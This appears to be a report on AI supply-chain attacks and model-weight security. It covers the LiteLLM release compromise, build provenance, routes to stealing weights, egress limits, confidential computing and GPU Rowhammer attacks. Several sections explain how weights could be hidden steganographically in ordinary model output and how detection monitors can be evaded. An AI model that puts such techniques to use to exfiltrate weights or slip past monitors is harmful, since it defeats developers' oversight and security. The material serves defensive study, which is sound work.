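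The incident began on 27 May, when the company accidentally published a configuration file on GitHub. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal tool, which let AI agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and identified the keys they needed to cancel, but they never cancelled the master key.

On 10 October, an attacker used that key to enter the tool and found a GitHub *token*, a kind of password for programs. The agents needed it only to propose changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave whoever held it all of the owner's rights. GitHub had issued the token after a two-factor login, so the attacker didn't have to pass that check.

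The attacker then added code to temporary copies of two of the company's projects. GitHub's automated build jobs ran the code, which sent out the secrets those jobs could read, including two engineers' tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attacker deleted the records of both jobs within minutes.

On the morning of 21 October, the attacker tried to change where LiteLLM's release system got its source code. The change needed approval, which the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to switch off that requirement. The system then took its code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, a repository the attacker controlled, whose name differs by one hyphen from the real `BerriAI/litellm`.

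A release still needed two people. Normally, an engineer started it, and a special account that worked only on a physical device in LiteLLM's office approved it. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start it and another's to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to attract less attention in the logs.

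The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared at 11:39 UTC on PyPI, the public index from which most people install Python packages. Seven minutes later, the system published it as ready-to-run container images. At 12:06, Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reported the attack. LiteLLM's staff found out shortly before 13:00, PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, and the last affected images were gone by 14:20.

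*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that the package added three files to the folder where Python keeps installed software, and that Python loaded two of them every time it started. A training job in the same Python environment would have run the malware even if it never used LiteLLM. One part collected cloud passwords, AI companies' access keys and other secrets and sent them to `litellm.dev`, an address that looked like LiteLLM's but wasn't. Another part checked every hour for further code to download and run.

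The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Automated systems and sites that copy PyPI account for some of these, so the number of infected machines is unknown. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run. By 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

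LiteLLM had tightened its security after March. It moved releases to a separate repository and added digital signatures to its images, among other changes listed in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026). It also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a particular automated release job, so the company has no permanent upload password to steal. All these measures were in place during the October attack, but they didn't stop it because, as LiteLLM later acknowledged, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. The signature and origin therefore looked correct to anyone who checked, as *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (KIberblick, 2026) notes.

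### Who signs what?

The simplest arrangement is for the publisher to sign the finished product. For a model, this usually means hashing every file in the repository and signing the list of hashes, so that swapping the configuration file or template invalidates the signature.

Attackers then have a reason to steal the publisher's private key. With *keyless signing*, a method offered by the open-source project Sigstore, the publisher doesn't keep a long-lived key. The release job proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts only minutes. The job signs the files, deletes its temporary key and records the signature in a public log that people can add to but not edit. LiteLLM switched to this method in November. The switch removed the risk of a stolen long-lived key, but keyless signing would not by itself have prevented October's attack, because the hijacked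 release job would have received a valid certificate.

*Build provenance* is a more detailed statement that names the source code, the build instructions and the hash of the resulting package. Ideally, the build service signs it instead of the publisher. The most common standard, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), defines three build levels above level 0, which provides no guarantees.

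| SLSA build level | What it requires | What a checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The producer supplies a record of how it built the package, which may be unsigned | How the producer claims to have built it |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | The package came from that service and nobody has altered it since |
| 3 | The service also separates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the build's own code | Even a malicious build script could not easily have forged the record |

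A checker also has to know what the provenance record should contain. If a package's provenance named `Berri-AI/litellm` as the source, the package should fail even if the signature were valid, but a program that checks only the signature would accept it.

SLSA was designed for ordinary software, and its build records omit much of what matters about a model, such as its training data. An *AI bill of materials* is meant to record this information by listing the datasets, starting model, software and settings used to make the model. Developers usually write these lists themselves, and a buyer can't check them by repeating the training.

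In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) propose having the training platform itself record how a model was trained. An engineer submits a dataset, a model and settings, but no code. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, records the software environment, and computes a SHA-256 hash of every input and output. It then signs a bill of materials that links the inputs to the outputs. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signature and compare the hashes with their own copies of the files.

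In their tests, the system reliably detected unauthorised changes to all the files it had recorded, with negligible performance overhead. The prototype supports only classification and regression in the TensorFlow library, which are much smaller tasks than training a large language model. The overhead from hashing might well stay small at that scale. At one gigabyte per second, a machine would hash ten terabytes of text in less than three hours, while training would take weeks.

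The ban on outside code is a bigger obstacle, because a leading AI company writes its own training code and changes it all the time. Vandendriessche and colleagues exclude outside code because an engineer who could run it on the training machine might falsify the record, but they suggest that secure hardware could eventually allow more freedom. For now, the platform provides strong evidence about the kind of training that fewer people worry about. Its users also have to trust whoever runs it, so the researchers suggest backing from a government consumer-protection agency.

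Records like these are useful only if somebody checks them before using the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every outside file must pass before it reaches a company's training or release systems. The file's producer signs claims about it, such as which data and code went into it and whether it includes custom loading code. These claims contain the file's hash, so an attacker can't reuse them for a different file.

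The gate checks the file's signatures, rejects unsafe formats and scans for malicious code. It then admits, blocks or quarantines the file and records the reasons. If an engineer downloads an unsigned model in pickle format, for example, the gate would quarantine it and require a safer format or evidence of its origin. If the company has a sandbox, the gate could also load the model there and block it if it tried to contact an outside server.

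The design seems sensible, particularly because it doesn't assume that everyone will sign their models. But nobody yet knows how well it works. Tan and colleagues present it in a short position paper and plan to measure, but have not yet measured, how long the checks take, how much work quarantined files create for staff, and how often the gate stops a harmless file. The last two could decide whether companies use it, since engineers who have to wait for routine downloads will look for a way around the gate.

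### A genuine origin doesn't make a package safe

In May 2026, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) infected packages from TanStack, a collection of popular tools for building websites. The malicious packages carried valid provenance, which is a signed statement from a build service about where a package came from and how the service built it. If an attacker gets malicious code into the build, that statement can still be accurate even though the package is malicious.

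LiteLLM's case differed slightly because the attacker changed which source code the release system used. Singh found that the published package didn't match the public source code for that version. Its build file had an extra line that copied in a folder named `cook`, and neither the line nor the folder appeared in the project's public history. Anyone who compared the package with its supposed source could have noticed the mismatch, but a signature check alone would have given no warning.

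Provenance lets people detect tampering between the source code and the finished package, and it forces attackers to do more work. It was never meant to prove a package harmless, and SLSA explicitly excludes organisations that deliberately produce malicious software. In March, the attackers could upload a malicious LiteLLM directly to PyPI with a stolen token, whereas in October an attacker had to take over the release system, get past an approval rule and leave evidence in several places. Public signature logs also help after an attack, because an attacker who deletes a company's build records can't delete the log entries.

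Another attack from May 2026 supports their case. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes a malicious version of the Python package for using Mistral AI's models. The hacking group TeamPCP published it on PyPI under a version number Mistral had never released. If Mistral's genuine packages always carried provenance from its own build system, a customer's software could have rejected any version without it, though the same rule would have accepted the TanStack packages.

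I find the supporters' reply convincing as a reason to use provenance, but it leaves a developer needing other checks for malicious code.

The easiest defence is to wait before installing new releases. KIberblick recommends waiting a few days and pinning the exact version and hash of every package. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM release less than two hours after it appeared, so even a one-day delay would have been enough to avoid it.

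Waiting works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime, as Machluf did. It also delays urgent repairs. When the attack happened, LiteLLM was giving paying customers a fix for a separate security flaw that it planned to disclose on 27 October. A user of the free version who waited a week after that date would have been running software with a publicly known flaw. Companies therefore need a way to make exceptions, but an attacker may try to exploit it by passing off a malicious release as an urgent fix.

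Companies can also limit what malicious code can do once it runs. Tan and colleagues recommend giving each program few permissions and restricting its access to files and the internet. The LiteLLM malware would have stolen little from a machine that held no passwords and couldn't contact `litellm.dev`. Blocking the destination was harder in JFrog's case because the stolen data went to Hugging Face, which many AI developers need. ThreatRoundup suggests letting servers download from the site but not upload to it.

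An engineer can read a template or a Python file, but nobody can rule out a backdoor by reading a model's weights. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their gate can't reliably detect one either. A signed record of each model's training data at least lets a company find out which of its models used a dataset that is later found to be poisoned.

All these signatures depend on nobody being able to work out a private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do that for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, the most widely used kinds today.

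In August 2024, NIST published cryptography standards designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, including two for digital signatures, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205. If today's signature methods become unsafe, developers can switch to these, but they will also have to re-sign the packages and models they already rely on.

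## What stops model weights from being copied out?

The developer has to keep people away from the file that holds the weights and, because some may reach it anyway, make copying it out slow and easy to notice. A signature can't reveal this kind of theft, because it only shows whether somebody has altered the model, and copying the weights doesn't alter them.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

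RAND listed 38 ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights. They fall into five groups, and most had already been used against other targets.

| Family | Routes | How it helps a thief | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software, including suppliers' software and AI tools | 14 | The attacker's code runs on a machine that can reach the weights | An intruder got into the password manager LastPass through a media program on an employee's home computer, which lacked a two-year-old repair |
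| Stolen logins and neglected side doors | 7 | The attacker looks like a legitimate user, or finds a copy that nobody guards | Attackers took Uber users' data from backups outside its main, better-protected systems |
| Physical access and eavesdropping | 10 | The attacker plants a device or picks up secrets nearby | People posing as overnight cleaners put keystroke recorders on a London bank's computers |
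| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Somebody with access does the copying | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade, because she opposed US policy in Central America |
| The model's own answers | 2 | The attacker asks questions and works backwards | Researchers recovered one part of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access |

Attackers often combine these routes. The LastPass intruder used the software flaw to record the employee's keystrokes, then used the password this captured to reach the company's secrets. A thief probably can't read terabytes of weights from the faint electrical signals a computer gives off, but might be able to read the key that decrypts the weights. A recruiter can also lie about who they are, which makes it easier to recruit an employee. If an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, for example, a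 spy can invent a scheme that would supposedly slow it down.

RAND asked its experts to rate how feasible each route was for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and any step that brings the attacker closer to the weights counts as a success. Eight routes scored 1 for every class up to OC3, which includes criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that needs to stop only criminals and insiders could reasonably give those eight a low priority.

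The scores are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but much less about break-ins, suppliers and spies. On the routes specific to AI, they agreed mainly that the answer was very uncertain. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024. The scores for weaker attackers are probably too low now, at least for the software routes, because an AI agent can solve hacking exercises that people using chatbots could not solve a year earlier.

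### The steps of a theft

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten controls that the company designed to stop most non-state attackers from stealing its most closely guarded weights. The controls interrupt different steps of a theft.

Suppose an email leads an engineer to a fake login page. If the company relies on passwords and six-digit codes, the page can pass both to the real site before the code expires. RAND cites a report of criminals selling a service that gets past such codes for $400 a month. A hardware key, a small device the engineer plugs in, prevents this attack. It signs a message from the website, and the signature is valid only for that site's address. The fake page has a different address, so the real site rejects any signature the thief collects there.

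The attacker might send malware instead. Anthropic's employees can run only approved software on their work devices, so an unknown program won't start. The restriction helps less if an approved program runs code from elsewhere. The malware in LiteLLM's October release ran inside Python, so a control that approved Python without checking its packages would have let it run.

Systems that hold Anthropic's weights accept logins only from approved devices that the company manages, so an attacker with a working login also needs one of those devices. But an attacker who steals a token issued after an earlier login can skip the login checks, as LiteLLM's attacker did.

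To keep model weights from being copied out, Anthropic makes users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen session. Its sensitive systems also refuse requests from unknown networks, so even a session that hasn't expired should be useless on the thief's own machines.

The attacker therefore has to work from inside, perhaps by controlling an engineer's laptop while the engineer is logged in. That laptop is an approved device on an approved network, and its owner has already used the hardware key. Segmentation then matters because the attacker still needs another flaw or account to reach the systems that hold the weights.

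Access to the weights requires two-person approval, so a second employee has to agree to any request. This should stop a lone insider or an attacker with one stolen account, but the attacker who targeted LiteLLM got past a similar rule with stolen tokens. The rule is much stronger if the second person approves from a separate device and no single account can remove the requirement.

An attacker who gets past all this may try to copy the weights into cloud storage they rent. If both storage accounts are with the same cloud provider, the copy may never cross the company's own internet connection. Anthropic uses the provider's settings to block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its protected area. It also collects logs from across its systems and automatically searches them for unusual activity, so it may notice any of the earlier steps.

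Anthropic explains what each control is for but doesn't publish results showing how well it works. The controls also protect only the copies the company knows about, which may not include a researcher's forgotten checkpoint. RAND therefore recommends keeping weights in a few monitored places. Even there, encryption protects weights only while they are stored or being transferred, because a chip ordinarily needs unencrypted weights in its memory to run the model.

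RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless that number fell to perhaps a few dozen, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A restricted interface could ease this disagreement by letting researchers run experiments on a model without letting them read or copy the weights.

### How long would the copying take?

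The size of the weights also helps protect them, because a large file takes time to send. *Egress controls* limit what data can leave a protected network, where it can go and how fast. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave its network, to make theft of the weights slower and easier to detect.

The time needed to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so it takes about 4.4 hours to send at one gigabit per second. A thief can shorten this by first storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. The model usually loses some accuracy but remains useful.

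| Limit on all outgoing traffic | Two terabytes | The same weights in a quarter of the bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Suppose the company needs two days to detect the transfer and a third day to confirm the theft and cut the connection. At one gigabit per second, the thief finishes on the first day. At 10 megabits per second, 16 percent of the weights have left by the time the connection is cut, or 65 percent if the thief compressed them first. At one megabit per second, the figures are 1.6 and 6.5 percent. It isn't clear how useful part of a model would be to a thief, so a company would be unwise to count a loss of more than a few percent as a success.

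The limit gives the company time to respond, but only if somebody notices the theft. If nobody does, a thief copying at one megabit per second has all the weights within about six months, although the model may be out of date by then. The limit also has to cover all outgoing connections together. If 100 machines can each send one megabit per second, the thief can copy at 100 megabits per second and needs less than two days.

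Setting limits also helped Anthropic by making it find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The company hopes eventually to make the limits low enough that even an attacker with deep access would struggle to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the 2026 report gives the limits, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for Anthropic's own models.

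RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would seriously hinder legitimate users without stopping thieves. Each view seems plausible for a different kind of system. A cluster that trains models can do most of its work while sending out very little data, but a server that answers customers has to send data out all day.

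### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A large AI service might send out a terabyte of text a day, or about 93 megabits per second on average. Its limit on outbound data can't be lower than that, so a thief who used the full amount could send out two terabytes in two days.

A thief who controls the server can hide the weights in normal-looking text to avoid sending long strings of numbers, which would be easy to spot. Wherever two words would fit equally well, the server picks one word to send a 0 or the other to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer collects the answers and decodes them. This is a form of *steganography*, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A filter that looks for strange text will probably miss it.

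Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed checking whether the model would really have chosen those words. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the server uses random numbers to choose among them. In one common method, the server chooses the token *i* with the highest value of

score(i) / T + noise(i)

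where *T* is a setting that controls how varied the text is. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt, the settings and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have chosen.

The system keeps a secure log of every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server checks a random sample of answers, without letting the thief know which ones. Checking takes considerably less compute than generating, because the server can process a finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. The sample can also be small. If the terabyte of daily text consists of two-kilobyte messages and 1 percent of them contain stolen data, checking one message in 5,000 would find about a thousand messages with stolen data a day.

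The calculation doesn't always give the same token, even on a server that hasn't been compromised. Computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can produce a slightly different total. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one is chosen. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this could happen at only about 2 percent of tokens. A thief who could choose between two tokens only at those points could send about 0.02 bits per token.

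The verifier therefore estimates how likely each token is, given the seed and ordinary rounding errors. It treats a plausible token as safe and labels an implausible one "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top few choices, or "dangerous" otherwise. A choice among *n* acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ *n* bits, so the sum of these amounts limits how much a thief could send without choosing tokens the verifier would reject.

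Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models, using 500 prompts from real conversations. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, they reduced the share of traffic that could carry stolen data to below 0.5 percent. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The one-day figure assumes that stolen data fills all the traffic. A thief who hid the data in readable text would already have been slower, so the defense would slow that thief by less than a factor of 200.

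The number of false alarms is harder to estimate. The paper gives the false-positive rate as below 1 percent in its summary and as 0.01 percent later on. If this is a rate per token and errors are independent, the system would falsely flag at least one token in 99 percent of honest 500-token answers at a 1 percent rate, and in about 5 percent of them at 0.01 percent. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the results for individual tokens into an alarm.

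In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. This rule raised false alarms on at least 98 percent of harmless streams of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed, because that thief always chose tokens the model ranked highly.

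Their alternative combines weak evidence from many answers. For each answer, it checks whether the server returned an unexpected token where the expected one had won by a wide margin, since rounding is less likely to explain that. It compares how often this happens with a cautious estimate of the rate in harmless traffic, *q*. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

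1 + λ × (A − q)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contained such a token and 0 if it didn't. The number λ works like the size of a bet that something is wrong, and the monitor sets it using earlier answers only. If *q* is 0.2, the largest permitted λ is 2.5. An answer with such a token then triples the evidence, and one without halves it. Five bad answers in a row would raise it from 1 to 243.

The monitor does this for seven margins and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If the traffic is harmless, the bets lose money or break even on average, so the average across margins is unlikely ever to reach 200. After allowing for errors in estimating *q*, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the prompts, model and server software resemble those used to estimate *q*.

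In tests on four models, the monitor caught a thief who didn't know the seed in every simulated attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knew the seed could hide data only in near-ties and was much harder to catch. The monitor caught every leak of about 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers on Qwen3-32B, but caught none on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced more harmless mismatches, which made leaks harder to distinguish.

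A longer test might have caught some of these leaks, but not those that stayed within the normal rate of mismatches. At 0.030 bits per token, a thief controlling all of the service's output would need nearly three years to send a one-terabyte model, assuming the service sends a terabyte a day and a token takes up about four bytes. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about seventeen answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent the theft of such small secrets.

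These checks also fail if the thief can alter the logs, predict which answers the verifier will check, or send data another way, such as through the timing of messages. The verification server needs its own trusted copy of the model, so the company has one more copy of the weights to protect.

### Copying a model's abilities without its weights

A rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Many developers do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version of their own model. A rival that does it without permission gets a different model with some of the same abilities, and has to supply the computing power and engineers to train it, whereas stolen weights are ready to run.

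RAND also considered *model extraction*, in which an attacker tries to calculate the actual weights from the model's answers. The OpenAI case shows that this can work for part of a model. RAND's experts disagreed about whether it could work for a whole model, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have collected billions of tokens from American models for distillation, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

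At least one detail in the warning is doubtful. According to the warning, DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were not released until August and September 2025. This doesn't disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason to treat the warning's dates and lists with caution.

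Egress limits do little to stop distillation. Ten billion tokens fill only about 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the two-terabyte file in the earlier example, and they leave as ordinary answers to paying customers. Rinberg's verifier would not flag them either, because the model did write those answers.

The developer has to look at the customers instead. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest. But each account may look unremarkable. According to the warning, the companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers and send requests through cloud providers, resellers and intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. If a developer blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another.

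The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could harm a genuine customer who is wrongly suspected, and distillers already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures. The third recommendation, sharing information between developers, cloud providers and resellers, carries less risk for customers. It could also reveal a campaign that looks too small to notice in any one company's records.

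## Can chips keep weights secret while a model runs?

Encryption ordinarily can't protect weights while a chip is using them, because the chip needs their real values to multiply them by numbers computed from the prompt, which it does for every token. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large language model. The server therefore decrypts the weights when it starts and keeps them readable in memory for as long as the model runs.

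On a rented server, others besides the developer can get at that memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the hypervisor (the program that divides a machine among customers), the host operating system, other customers on the same machine and anyone with physical access to it. *Confidential computing* uses features built into the chips to keep them all out.

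### How a server gets the key

Suppose a developer rents a server with an Intel processor and several NVIDIA GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. The developer's software runs inside a *confidential virtual machine*. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host operating system never have, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. Intel calls this feature TDX, and AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. The GPUs also start in a confidential mode, and data is then encrypted as it travels between the processor and the GPUs and from one GPU to another.

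At this point the weights are still encrypted on the server's disk. The developer keeps the decryption key on a separate server called a key broker, which must check what the rented machine is running before sending it the key. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded, called the *measurement*. It signs the measurement with a private key whose certificate leads back to Intel, and the GPU adds a signed report that leads back to NVIDIA. This signed evidence is called *attestation*.

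The broker checks the signatures and compares the measurement with one the developer approved. If the signatures are valid and the measurements match, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this virtual machine can open, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. If the cloud operator had changed even one character of the software, the measurements would not have matched and the broker would not have sent the key.

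Attestation can also show an outsider which model is running without revealing its weights. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server software computes a hash of the weights it has loaded and adds the hash to the signed evidence. An auditor who has tested the same weights, for example for resistance to malicious prompts, can publish the results with the weights' hash. A customer can then check that the tested model is the one in use. The customer has to trust the server software to report the right hash, so the software is open source.

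### Whom does this keep out?

If the chips work as intended, neither the cloud operator's administrators, who run the server, nor other customers can read the weights. But the chips don't protect the weights from anyone who controls the approved software, because that software handles them decrypted.

A measurement identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. If an engineer adds a line that copies the weights to an outside address and the developer approves that version, the measurement will match and the broker will release the key. The same would happen if a malicious package like LiteLLM's October release got into the server software before approval. Unmitigated Risk's *Attestation, What It Really Proves and Why Everyone Is About to Care* describes attestation as evidence, not a guarantee. The strength of that evidence depends on the system that produced it, how well that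 system protects its signing key, and whether the checker understands what the signature covers.

Confidential computing therefore helps against an insider who maintains the machines, but much less against one who can change or approve the software that runs on them. It also doesn't control what the approved software sends out, so the developer still needs limits on outgoing data.

### How much slower does the model run?

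Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, point out that most operators would give up confidentiality if it halved their output. They tested a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) report tests on the older H100.

| Test | Hardware | Task | Loss of speed |
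|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Answering prompts | 4–8%, shrinking with larger batches and longer inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Answering prompts with Mistral-7B | About 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Answering prompts with Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well configured | Answering prompts | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, poorly configured or unfavourable workload | Answering prompts | 30–40% |
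| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, whereas the table shows the drop as a percentage of normal speed. In their setup, users would also have waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token of an answer.

Much of the variation probably comes from software. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not slow the GPU's arithmetic, but it increased the time to send each instruction from the processor to the GPU from 3.5 microseconds to about 15.7. In a simplified model, a step that needed about 181 such instructions took 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single instruction, it took only 4 percent longer.

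Software changes of this kind can't remove the performance loss in training, which came entirely from encrypting the traffic among GPUs. A loss of 10 to 13 percent would add about ten days to two weeks to a 90-day training run. The largest runs use many servers, but Asad and Grunseid tested only one. They expect confidential mode to complicate traffic between servers but did not measure the effect, so the loss for a leading developer's biggest training runs is still unknown.

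### Locking a model on a customer's own machines

A cloud company usually has little reason to attack its customers. Weights are harder to keep secret when a government or business insists on running a developer's model on its own servers, because the developer then has to send them to an organisation that might want to copy them.

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest. An OPAQUE executive said it "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The developer signs a list of conditions for decrypting the weights and can withdraw access later if those conditions change, but this can't recover any weights the customer has already copied.

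The standard adds some protection to the exchange with the key broker. Before each launch, the customer's server asks the broker for a single-use random challenge. The signed evidence must include this challenge, so the customer can't reuse evidence from an earlier launch. It must also include the measurement and the new virtual machine's temporary public key. The broker checks that the evidence is recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates, then encrypts the decryption key with that public key.

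OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an H100 and on confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors at two cloud companies. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the customer's server as one ordinary Python program, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key. The accompanying test suite has 91 checks, but these also use made-up certificates and skip the GPU's signatures. According to Pogorelec, passing them confirms that the code follows the standard's logic, but a developer would still have to test the actual machine.

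Even a perfect implementation would leave a serious problem, because the broker relies on a valid signature and can't distinguish one made by a genuine chip from one made with a private key extracted from a chip.

### TEE.fail

Researchers had already extracted such keys. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack named after *trusted execution environments*, the general term for protected areas like confidential virtual machines.

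The attack requires physical access to the server. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to record the data passing between them. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The recorded data is encrypted, but Intel and AMD use a deterministic method, in which the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker can therefore see when a value repeats without being able to read it, and the researchers used these patterns to work out secret keys.

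They recovered keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems that still counted as trustworthy, in some cases including the private keys that sign attestations. They also showed that these keys could defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection, by running AI software unprotected while the attestation evidence indicated that it was protected. A customer with a stolen attestation key could in principle deceive a key broker in the same way and receive the decryption key on a machine where the weights are readable.

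AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because SEV-SNP was never meant to stop physical attacks. SC Media reports that Intel plans none either. That position is reasonable for a developer whose own guards control who can open a server. It is much less reassuring for a developer who rents servers from a cloud company, whose technicians have physical access, and least reassuring for one whose model runs in a customer's building.

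Some attacks on confidential computing need no physical access. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In 2024, the HyperTheft attack extracted model weights by exploiting patterns in encrypted memory. A developer who relies on confidential computing therefore has to install the manufacturers' security updates and have the broker reject machines without them, although TEE.fail worked on updated machines too.

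### Changing the weights in memory

An attacker can also damage a running model without being able to read it. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. If a program accesses one row of memory cells often enough in a short time, it can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row and turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Security researchers have studied this effect, called *Rowhammer*, in ordinary computer memory since 2014.

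In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that Rowhammer also works on a GPU. Using a program with no special permissions, they flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card. In a test where the attacker and the victim took turns on the same card, one flipped bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 percent to 0.1 percent. Accuracy fell below 1 percent in all five models they tested.

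One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store weights. A common 16-bit format uses five of its bits for an exponent, which sets the size of the number. Changing the first of these from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. This huge value carries into later layers, where it overwhelms the other values.

NVIDIA advised customers to switch on *error-correcting code* (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flipped bit. ECC stopped GPUHammer, but it slowed AI models by up to 10 percent and used 6.25 percent of the A6000's memory.

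The defence lasted about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation cards with ECC switched off, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. At that rate, two or three bits sometimes flip within the same small block of memory. The cards' ECC can detect two flipped bits but not repair them, and with three it may miscorrect the data without reporting an error.

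With ECC on, the attack caused an unrepairable error on the A6000 about once an hour, which made the card unusable until someone reset it. The researchers also gained full administrator rights over the host computer. Preparation took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. An administrator can read whatever ordinary software holds in memory, so the attack could be used to steal models as well as corrupt them.

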